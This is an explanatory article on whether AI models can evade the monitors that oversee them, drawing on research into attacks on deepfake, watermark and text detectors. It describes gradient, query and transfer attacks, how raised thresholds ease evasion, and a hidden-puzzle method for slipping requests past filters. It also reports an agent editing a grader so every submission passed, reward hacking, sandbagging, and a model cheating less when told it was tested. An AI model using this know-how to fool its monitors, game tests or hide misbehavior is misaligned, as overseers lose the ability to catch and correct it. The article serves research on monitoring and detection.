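# Can an AI Model Learn to Evade the Classifier That Monitors It? The Evidence from Media Forensics

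## Detectors, monitors and what it means to evade one

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from labelled examples instead of from a programmer. Media forensics, the study of whether images and recordings are authentic, uses learned classifiers as detectors of fake or machine-made images, recordings and text. AI developers use similar classifiers as monitors, which check whether an AI model's action, output or internal state is harmful. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes these monitors as the main oversight of the agents that AI companies run internally. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor.

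Evasion means getting a fake or harmful item classified as genuine or harmless while the item still serves its purpose. The attacker is whoever or whatever searches for such items, whether a forger, a chatbot user, or a training process with no intent. It is hard to test directly how well a monitor would work against an AI model optimized to evade it. But detectors of fakes have been subject to roughly this kind of attack for two decades, and researchers have measured the results.

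### From a score to a verdict

A detector takes in an item x as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in three colours) and computes a single score, f(x). The function f has adjustable parameters, often millions of them, and training adjusts these until the fake examples score high and the genuine ones score low. The detector flags an item if f(x) is above a threshold, τ, and passes it otherwise. Monitors work the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind developed to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. It converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and a score above τ can trigger a safeguard where the model would otherwise have continued answering.

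This procedure favors any feature that happened to separate the training examples, so the score isn't guaranteed to track fakery or harm itself. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) divides forensic methods into high-level ones, which look for oddities such as unnatural blinking or head pose, and low-level ones, which detect pixel patterns left by the generating software. Low-level methods can catch fakes that people would miss, but they tend to work poorly on new kinds of data, and resizing or re-encoding a file can disrupt them. An attacker can also disturb the pixel pattern alone without making the picture look less convincing.

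Two rates describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold τ. The true positive rate is the share of fake or harmful items that it flags; the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of genuine or harmless items that it flags. Raising τ lowers both. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the classifier's performance in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, fakes tend to score as more genuine than genuine items do. An attacker can push a working detector below 0.5, though it should never fall that low by accident.

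A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly in use, because AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose the scores of fakes and genuine items follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.95. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector catches about 75% of fakes, but at 1% it catches half, and at 0.1% only 22%. For this reason, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced a set of monitors for Anthropic's Claude models, gives true positive rates at fixed false positive rates.

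### Rare harms and false alarms

The low end of the false positive scale matters because harmful items are rare. Take 1,000,000 actions by AI agents, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches practically all 10. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. In symbols, the probability that an alarm is real is

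(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001,

so a person working through the alarms would find about one real case in a thousand. Overall accuracy is no help as a measure, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of the actions. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks: under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. In the example, even to make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to bring the false positive rate down to about 0.001%, a thousandth of where it started.

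Developers set their thresholds accordingly. When Kramár and colleagues chose τ, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tuned classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while the previous version had refused 0.38%.

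In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had language models review logs of agents at work. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good grade) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability on purpose). But at that rate, a million harmless logs would produce 50,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers are useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but do not yet look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

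When a developer raises the threshold τ to spare reviewers and ordinary users from false alarms, evasion also becomes easier. If a harmful action scores 0.97, the attacker has to find a version that scores about 0.47 lower when τ is 0.5, but only 0.02 lower when τ is 0.95. Any version that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.95, as do versions that score between the two thresholds.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

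An adversarial example is an item that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier misclassifies it. In Carlini and Farid's notation, the attacker starts with a fake x that the detector flags and looks for a small change δ that brings the score f(x + δ) below the threshold τ. Their example is the profile picture of Andrew Walz, a US congressional candidate whom a 17-year-old student had made up. A detector rated the synthetic face 87% fake, but rated it 99% real after a change too small to see.

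Many changes to an image, each too small to see, can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. In the simplest kind of classifier, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so an attacker who shifts every number by a tiny amount ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Neural networks are more complicated, but they behave roughly like a weighted sum when the changes to an image are small. Text can't be changed in such tiny steps, because a writer either swaps a word or leaves it. Someone attacking a text classifier therefore has to reword the text and check that its meaning survives.

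How the attacker finds the change depends on what he or she can see of the classifier.

| What the attacker has | How the search goes | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's parameters | Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score falls fastest, and step along it | White-box attack |
| Scores for submitted items | Try changes and keep those that lower the score | Query attack |
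| Verdicts only | The same trial and error, with far less to learn from each attempt | Query attack |
| A substitute classifier | Prepare the item against the substitute, then try it on the real one | Transfer attack |
| Nothing | Apply general processing, such as recompression, that tends to weaken the evidence | Laundering |

A member of the public using a commercial chatbot is near the bottom of this table. They see a refusal or an answer, and may lose their account after too many refusals. A training process can be at the top if the developer feeds the monitor's scores or gradients into it.

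Whatever access an attacker has to the detector, the altered item must still serve its purpose. A fake portrait that passes because it has turned into gray noise is useless to a forger. The same limit applies to people who disguise harmful requests to an AI model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under the other, so an attacker who evades the monitor this way gets much less capable help. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured, because the gap between the two disguises suggests that someone could find a third that lowers accuracy less. The limit also affects which evasions should count as successes. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attack requests to test their monitors, they checked that the answers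 were still harmful, since a rewrite can pass a monitor simply by becoming harmless.

### How developers monitor AI models

One common monitor is a separate classifier that reads the model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* paired an input classifier with an output classifier, which together cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to under 5%. The input classifier can miss a request that looks harmless until the answer begins, and the output classifier can miss an answer that looks harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer as the model produces it, along with the preceding conversation.

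Another approach uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. The developer writes instructions describing what to look for, appends the request or the agent's log, and asks for a verdict. A judge can follow a long chain of events. In one log that Hall and Thompson used, an OpenAI model was supposed to write programs for a coding contest but instead edited the function that graded them so that every submission would pass. All the judges identified this as cheating. But a judge relies on text that the user or agent under review partly wrote. Hall and Thompson cite a warning from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that one judge model would often uncritically adopt the agent's perspective. A judge can also be expensive; Kramár and colleagues estimate that one about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of running that model.

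Probes need much less computation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads those activations. Because the model has already computed them, a probe can score every token as it appears and flag harm in the middle of an answer, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of weights and averages the results over the whole text. A short harmful request inside a very long document barely changes that average. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks placed in long documents. The design they settled on, which scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, missed 3%.

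Probes can monitor for misconduct by the model as well as misuse by its users. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an agent's cheating from its activations. Developers also layer different types of monitor, so that those that are cheap to run check everything and more expensive ones check only what looks suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers that begin with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and finally a human response.

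### Who or what does the learning

Whether an AI model can learn to evade its monitor is really three questions, and they differ in who does the searching.

A user may search for inputs that make the model do harm without setting off the monitor. Only the user learns anything in that case, about both the model and its monitor. Companies can study this fairly directly by having testers attack the system, as Cunningham and colleagues' testers did for more than 1,700 hours.

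Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor, without anyone, including the model, intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and an algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. If a flag from the monitor lowers the reward, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor misses. When both earn the same reward, the algorithm can't favor good behavior, and when misbehavior earns extra, it will favor undetected misbehavior. OpenAI treats this as a practical design problem and devotes a section of its account to monitoring agents without creating an incentive for evasion.

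Or the model might work out an evasion by itself, while in use. It would have to notice that it is probably being monitored, guess what the monitor reacts to, and adjust its actions accordingly, mostly without practice. There is some early evidence about the first step. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test, presented as tentative, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut, and in 7% when a line was added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Behaving better when told of a test is still far from defeating a classifier.

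Media forensics is a useful comparison mainly because its experiments have known answers. A researcher who generates 10,000 fake faces knows that every one is fake and can count how many the detector passes before and after an attack. Nobody has that count for monitors in real use. OpenAI has acknowledged, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehavior its monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The forensic literature also covers close equivalents of two of the three searches. Forgers test their fakes against a detector much as users probe a monitor, and engineers have long trained image generators directly against classifiers, which resembles training an AI model under a monitor. The literature has no good counterpart to a model that plans its own evasion, since an image generator has no awareness of the detector. It can help with that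 question only indirectly, by showing how much an attacker needs to know about a classifier and how many attempts successful evasion takes.

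## How similar harmful and harmless outputs can become before detection fails

A better detector would catch some of the fakes that a weaker one misses. But if fakes resemble genuine items closely enough, every detector must either miss many of them or raise many false alarms. Researchers have worked out how close the two must be for this to happen, and in some settings how much an attacker must change to bring them that close.

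### The limit on every detector

Think of a source of fakes, M, and a source of genuine items, H, each of which produces every possible item with some probability. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much these probabilities differ. For any set of items E, compare the probability that a fake belongs to E with the probability that a genuine item does. TV is the largest gap that any choice of E gives:

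TV = max over E of |P_M(E) − P_H(E)|

TV is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when no item can come from both. Suppose 30% of fake product reviews mention a discount, 20% of genuine ones do, and the reviews are otherwise alike. The set of reviews that mention a discount then gives the widest gap, 30% minus 20%, so TV is 0.1.

A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set, namely the items it flags. The gap between its true positive rate and its false positive rate therefore can't exceed TV. Since the share of missed fakes is 1 minus the true positive rate, it follows that

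share of fakes missed + false positive rate ≥ 1 − TV.

Statisticians call this Le Cam's lemma. In the example, the sum can't fall below 0.9. A detector that flags every mention of a discount reaches this limit, since it misses 70% of fakes and has a false positive rate of 20%. In general, a detector reaches the limit if it flags each item that M is more likely to produce than H. This requires knowing both probabilities exactly, which nobody does for real text or images.

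Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUC. At a false positive rate of x, the true positive rate is at most x + TV, and it can't exceed 1. The area under that line is

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

When the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and fake media is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. The required TV is higher when false alarms must be rare. Catching 90% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89. With a TV of 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most 10.1% of fakes.

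Even these figures overstate how many fakes a detector can catch. The two bell curves described earlier, with an AUC of 0.95, have a TV of about 0.75. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the inequality sets an upper limit of about 75% of fakes caught, but the best threshold on those scores catches only 22%.

### Has machine text reached the limit?

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as language models get better at imitating people. Nobody can measure TV directly on real text because there are too many possible passages, so they tested the assumption in two simpler settings. First, they built an artificial language of three-token sequences with known probabilities and trained small neural networks on it. Larger networks had a smaller TV. Second, they sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with text from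 the web. The estimated TV again fell as the models grew. This is fairly weak evidence about real text, since merging tokens into five groups can only hide differences. A model could match the group frequencies and still choose different words.

Sadasivan and colleagues also attacked working detectors by having another language model paraphrase machine-written news passages up to five times. One detector looked for a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that a developer plants in a model's output. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of machine-written passages it caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. The share caught by a trained classifier from OpenAI fell from 100% to 60%. A third detector, DetectGPT, uses the probabilities a language model assigns to a passage and to slightly altered versions of it. Its AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.252. Human raters rated how well the paraphrases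 preserved the content on a five-point scale, and 70% of one paraphrasing model's output and 83% of another's received one of the top two marks.

The paraphrased text in these results was still distinguishable from human text. DetectGPT's AUC of 0.252 is far below chance, which means it usually rated human text as more likely to be machine-generated than the paraphrases. Reversing its verdicts would give an AUC of 0.748, which by the formula above is possible only if TV is at least 0.29.

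The limit also applies to smaller groups of writers. H can stand for the writing of one person or one community, and if a model imitates that community well, a detector must either miss the model's text or falsely flag the community's own writing. A low average false positive rate can hide these errors. Making a detector robust to paraphrasing can also cause false positives. One design stores everything a model writes and flags any text that resembles a stored passage. If a teacher asked the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the store would then contain a near copy, and the detector would flag the student's original, as it did every time in the experiments.

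### Using noise to make images overlap

An attacker who works with images can create overlap on purpose. If two pictures differ only by a faint pattern, enough random noise makes it impossible to tell which of them lies underneath. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a theorem about this for image watermarks, which are patterns that developers add so that a detector can later recognize their generator's pictures. The attacker adds Gaussian noise and then restores a clean picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. (Regenerating an image in this way is also a form of laundering.) For every detector,

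evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ))) ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- Evasion error is the share of watermarked images that the detector takes for unmarked, and spoofing error is the share of unmarked images that it takes for watermarked, both after the treatment.
- W is the Wasserstein distance between watermarked and unmarked images. It is the smallest average distance by which someone would have to move the images of one kind to turn them into the other, where the distance between two images is the square root of their summed squared pixel differences.
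- ᾱ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much of the picture survives the noise. The attacker multiplies every pixel value by √ᾱ and adds noise with variance 1 − ᾱ.
- erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. erf(z) is the probability that a value from a bell curve lies within z√2 standard deviations of the average.

If W = 1 and ᾱ = 0.8, the numerator is √0.8 ≈ 0.894 and the denominator is 2√0.4 ≈ 1.265, which gives a ratio of 0.707. Since erf(0.707) ≈ 0.68, the two error rates add up to at least 0.32. A detector that never flagged an unmarked image would therefore miss at least 32% of the watermarked ones. Restoring the picture doesn't help the detector, and the theorem holds for any method of removing the noise, because processing both kinds of image in the same way can't increase the total variation distance between them.

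Images with real watermarks are further from unmarked images than this. Saberi and colleagues tested the attack on 100 photographs and their watermarked versions. In the table, t is the fraction of the diffusion model's noise steps that the attacker applies, so a larger t means more noise.

| Watermark | Average distance from the unmarked image | AUC at t = 0.1 | AUC at t = 0.2 | AUC at t = 0.3 |
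|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0.579 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.539 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.876 | 0.644 | 0.568 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.781 |
| TreeRing | 117.58 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

The distances in the table are upper limits on W. If W were 4.19, the theorem would guarantee a minimum error of only about 0.00003 at ᾱ = 0.8. To restore the guarantee of 0.32, an attacker would have to lower ᾱ to about 0.19, which leaves more noise than picture. Yet the first four detectors did little better than chance at t = 0.2. Much of that failure probably came from weaknesses in the detectors, since the theorem's minimum applies even to the best possible detector and these four were worse than that.

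TreeRing, which changes the picture most, resisted the noise well but failed against a transfer attack. Saberi and colleagues trained a substitute classifier that told TreeRing images from unmarked ones with more than 99.8% accuracy, so the two kinds hardly overlapped. Changes of at most 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value, chosen to mislead the substitute, lowered the real detector's AUC to 0.14. StegaStamp resisted the attack until the changes reached 12 steps, which can leave visible traces. A large distance between fake and genuine items therefore makes good detection possible, but the particular detector in use can still be evaded.

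Saberi and colleagues extended the argument to classifiers that detect deepfakes without relying on a watermark. Suppose a developer wants the classifier to give the same verdict 99% of the time when someone adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the features it extracts from an image. If σ is larger than the typical difference between real and fake images, a classifier that ignores the noise must also ignore much of that difference. With W measured between the features of real and fake images, their formula limits the AUC to about 0.97 when σ is half of W, 0.83 when σ equals W, and 0.69 when σ is twice W.

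They tested this on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated face videos, by training the last layers of two standard image networks with different amounts of noise. The classifiers that tolerated more noise had lower AUCs. But the experiments used random noise, not the deliberate changes an attacker would make. The theorem explains why tolerating more noise makes detection worse, which matters for defenses that add Gaussian noise, but it doesn't establish how much tolerance is enough to stop an attacker.

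### When the detector sees many items

The argument so far assumes that the detector judges each item alone. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has many items from one source, such as all the posts of a social media account. Unless the two sources are identical, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of n independent items from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

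In the product review example, a genuine account mentions a discount in about 80 of 400 reviews and a fake account in about 120, and chance rarely moves either count by more than 20. A detector that counts mentions has an AUC of only 0.55 on a single review, but about 0.95 on 100 reviews and more than 0.99 on 400. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, reaching an AUC of A takes on the order of (1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − A)) items, so halving the TV quadruples the number. Fewer are enough if fakes sometimes contain something that genuine items never do. If a phrase appears in 10% of a model's posts and never in a person's, there is a 99% chance of identifying the model from 44 posts.

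In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged passages in pairs. In theory, adding two independent bell-curve scores would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so training on pairs may have improved the classifier in some other way. In other tests, the AUC of OpenAI's detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered the detectors' performance by about 15%, but they still did better on longer text.

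Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the extra samples are often unavailable or not independent. A teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times, and sentences in one essay depend on each other. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, but find that detection needs more samples as the dependence between them grows.

An AI agent can produce thousands of actions a day, so a small but constant difference from a harmless agent should become detectable. But the developer would learn only that something is wrong with the agent, not which action caused the damage, and perhaps only after the damage was done. Collecting more actions also helps much less if the agent rarely misbehaves, and a single catastrophic action gives the monitor only one sample. Suppose harmful actions have a TV of 0.1 from harmless ones and make up 1% of the agent's actions.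 The TV between its overall behavior and that of a harmless agent is then only 0.001, so by the formula, detection needs 10,000 times as many actions as it would if every action were harmful.

### An attacker with a limited budget

More samples stop helping the detector once the attacker can make the two sources identical. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, studied how much change this takes. They describe a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender receives a long sequence of symbols and has to decide whether it came from the genuine source. The attacker starts with a sequence from another source and may edit it before the defender sees it, as long as the average distortion per symbol stays within a fixed limit. The defender has to choose a rule whose false positive rate falls exponentially as the sequences get longer. Within these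 constraints, the defender tries to minimize the share of missed fakes, and the attacker tries to maximize it.

To make the game solvable, Barni and Tondi let the defender look only at how often each symbol occurs. The best rule then compares these frequencies, P, with those of the genuine source, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is 0 when they match and grows as they differ. The defender flags the sequence if the divergence exceeds a limit that depends on the false positive requirement. This rule is best whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work it out in advance, and does best by editing the sequence to make its divergence as small as the budget allows.

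Barni and Tondi call the set of sources that an attacker can disguise in this way the indistinguishability region. The share of fakes the defender misses shrinks exponentially with sequence length when the source is outside this region, but no rule available to the defender achieves that for a source inside it. The region is larger when the defender knows the genuine source only from training examples, as with any learned detector.

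Barni and Tondi's later paper, *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014), expresses the result as a single number, the security margin. This is the largest average distortion at which a defender can still tell the sources apart. It equals the earth mover distance between them, which is the least change needed to turn one set of frequencies into the other. In the review example, a forger who removes the mention of a discount from one in ten fake reviews matches the genuine rate of 20%, and the defender can't detect the account by counting mentions, however many reviews there are. If the forger can edit only one in twenty, the rate stays at 25% and the defender can detect the account with enough reviews.

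The defender in this game is weaker than a modern detector because it considers only symbol frequencies. An attacker who corrects the frequencies might leave another trace, such as an unnatural order of symbols, that a fuller analysis would find. Still, the game shows that when an attacker knows the defender's rule, success depends on how much change the attacker can make compared with how far apart the sources are.

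### Can a harmful action look harmless and still do harm?

A forger can usually change an output a great deal, since a machine-written essay that is statistically identical to a student's is still usable. An attacker who wants to do harm may have less freedom, because working instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever writes them. If content alone determined whether each output was harmful, no output could belong to both groups, so TV would be 1 and the limits above would not rule out even a perfect detector.

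Overlap can still arise because the monitor has only part of the relevant information. A command that deletes a folder of backups is routine if the owner asked for it and destructive otherwise. A monitor given only the command can't separate the two cases, however well its developer trains it, but one that is also given the owner's instructions often can. An attacker can produce the same overlap by splitting a harmful project into steps that are each harmless. In these cases, the developer can reduce the lowest error rate the monitor can reach by giving it more of the conversation or of the agent's work. Someone who has to judge a single image file doesn't have that option.

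Some outputs can also closely imitate ordinary work and still do harm. A deliberately planted software bug can be identical to an honest mistake, so no monitor could infer the intent from the code alone. A monitor could still flag the bug, and if the agent planted many, its error rate would eventually stand out. The disguised requests that Cunningham and colleagues tested are an intermediate case, since the model still answered them but less accurately. That loss of accuracy is a kind of distortion, and how much of it an attacker can accept depends on the attacker's purpose. Nobody has measured a security margin for harmful actions like the one Barni and Tondi could calculate for sequences of symbols.

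### Harm that takes too much computation to recognize

Two kinds of output can also have almost no overlap and still be too hard to tell apart in practice. Language models choose their words using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. This puts the TV between machine and human text close to 1, because a person is extremely unlikely to write exactly what the generator would have produced. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that no efficient detector could exploit this difference without the seed, so their limit still holds in practice, apart from a negligible correction.

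*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to filters that screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harm. Its main theorem concerns filters on prompts and uses a time-lock puzzle. Such a puzzle is quick to make and hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation that extra machines can't speed up. In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random numbers that would normally determine the wording of an innocent prompt. The resulting prompt reads like any other. A specially built model extracts the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request, while a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell that the prompt contains a hidden request.

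The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that there are many possible innocent prompts, and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, a similar proof applies to every polynomial-time filter, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

A second theorem covers output filters and holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model. For any model, there is another, about equally fast, that produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. The proof needs an unusual definition of harm. Ball and colleagues treat harmfulness as a function that neither the filter nor the model can consult while running. The function they construct solves a puzzle hidden in the output, so an output counts as harmful because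 of a message that no efficient reader could find.

Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof is contrived, and they note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. They defend their results by comparing them to cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to real attacks. In 2016 thieves used such a weakness to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to claim that a filter can stop every possible model. But the theorems don't show that ordinary training would produce a model that hides requests in puzzles, or that the harms people care about, such as stolen data or a working weapon, are hard to recognize.

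Experiments with actual filters give less extreme results. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) found that spending more computation on filtering lowered the estimated rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero for every type of model and filter tested. This plateau may reflect Dutt's choice of filters rather than a limit on all filters.

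The theorem about prompts also doesn't cover monitors that read a model's activations. A model that solves the puzzle has to compute the hidden request before acting on it, so a probe could in principle detect the request then without solving the puzzle itself.

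## Evasion by an attacker who can inspect or query the detector

The TreeRing detector separated marked from unmarked images almost completely, but it still failed because an attacker found the few changes that affected its score. How hard such changes are to find depends mostly on whether the attacker can get the detector's parameters, its scores or only its verdicts.

### Following the gradient

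The gradient of a detector is a list with one entry for every number in the item. The entry gᵢ gives the rate at which the score f(x) rises as the i-th number rises. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

A small change to the input changes the detector's score by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th input number and gᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to that number. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε can therefore lower the score by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) by shifting each number by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its gᵢ. An attacker who has the detector's parameters can compute every gᵢ in about the time it takes to compute a few scores.

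The approximation gets worse as δ grows, so the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The aim is to

minimize f(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for example the largest change to any one number. The attacker can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest δ that passes, which shows how fragile the detector is. Gradient methods can't easily handle the threshold condition. Carlini and Farid therefore minimized ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), and searched for a weight c just large enough to get the image past the detector.

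### Carlini and Farid's attacks

The main target was a detector that seemed unusually robust. Its developers had trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. The detector also recognized images from ten other generators, with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher on most. Its AUC stayed above 0.94 after ordinary compression and blurring.

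| What Carlini and Farid changed | What the attacker needs | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest bit of the pixel values | The parameters, and a new calculation for each image | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| A patch of visible noise covering 1% of the picture | The parameters, but only once, since the same patch works on any fake | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| One group of the generator's inputs | The parameters, once, and control of the generator | 0.99 | 0.17 |
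| The lowest bit, using a substitute detector | No access to the real detector | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Flipping the lowest bit changes a colour value by one step out of 255, which is too small to see. When Carlini and Farid did this to 1% of the pixels, half of the fakes passed as real, and at 4%, 89.7% did. When they could change every pixel, the AUC fell to 0.0005, meaning the detector scored almost every altered fake as more likely to be real than almost every real photograph. Reversing the detector's labels wouldn't help, because unaltered fakes would then pass.

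The third attack changes the inputs to the image generator, StyleGAN, rather than adding anything to the finished picture. StyleGAN takes one group of inputs for features such as pose and hair length and another for details such as freckles. Carlini and Farid found a single setting of the second group that made faces pass the detector whatever the first group contained. The new faces differed slightly from the originals but were just as photorealistic, so they would still suit a forger who needs a plausible stranger for a profile picture.

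Carlini and Farid also defeated a second detector, which looks for frequency patterns that generators leave behind. When they flipped the lowest bit of half the pixels in ProGAN images, its true positive rate fell from 99% to 0%. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) call this work pioneering in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*. Before it, researchers had mostly judged such detectors by how well they handled new generators and ordinary processing.

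### Why such small changes were enough

Compression usually alters a picture much more than flipping the lowest bits does, yet it hardly reduced the detector's performance. One reason is that the developers had included compressed and blurred images in the training data. Another is that compression isn't aimed at the detector, and surviving random damage is weak evidence that a detector would survive an attack. Suppose the detector's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image, with weights of equal size. If someone shifts each number up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by √150,528 ≈ 388 times the effect of a single shift. An attacker who chooses the direction of each shift can move the score by the full 150,528 times, about 388 times as far as random shifts of the same size.

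This applies to any image classifier, but the forensic detector was especially fragile. A distortion of 0.02, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, cut its true positive rate to 50% at a false positive rate of 5%. Reducing an object classifier with the same design and image size to chance took over 16 times as much distortion. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.02 changes each color value by about 0.00005, while the smallest step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. Saving the image therefore rounded the changes away, so Carlini and Farid turned to whole-bit changes.

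The difference probably comes from the evidence that each classifier uses. Dogs and cats differ in shapes that cover much of the picture, while a real and a synthetic face may differ only in a faint pixel pattern. If a detector gives different verdicts on two pictures that differ only in that pattern, an attacker can switch the verdict with a change no larger than the pattern, however good the detector is.

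This detector may also have learned to rely partly on an irrelevant artifact of JPEG compression. Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that had fooled it on 2,000 images and found a regular structure on the same 8-by-8 grid that JPEG compression uses. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that compression had left an artifact in the training images.

Detectors not trained on fakes can have the same weakness. Some pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds it, and flag the image if the copy is very close to the original, as it tends to be for generated images. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, made imperceptible changes to generated images that widened this gap between original and copy, so that the fakes passed as real. The attack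 significantly reduced the performance of three such detectors on images from three recent generators, even after the images were degraded in ways that occur in ordinary use.

An attacker who has a detector's parameters can also target the features from which it computes its score. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*, adjusted the exposure, blur and noise of fake faces until these features had nearly the same distribution as those of real faces. Overlap between fake and genuine items limits every detector, but this attacker only has to create overlap in the features that one detector uses.

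### Fake video

A forger who posts a video usually can't control how the platform compresses it, and compression can erase a change chosen to fool the detector. In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) tested this with face-swapped and otherwise manipulated videos against XceptionNet and MesoNet, two networks that judge each frame separately. The table gives the percentage of fake frames that passed in uncompressed video and after JPEG compression of each frame.

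| What the attacker used | Queries per frame | XceptionNet | MesoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
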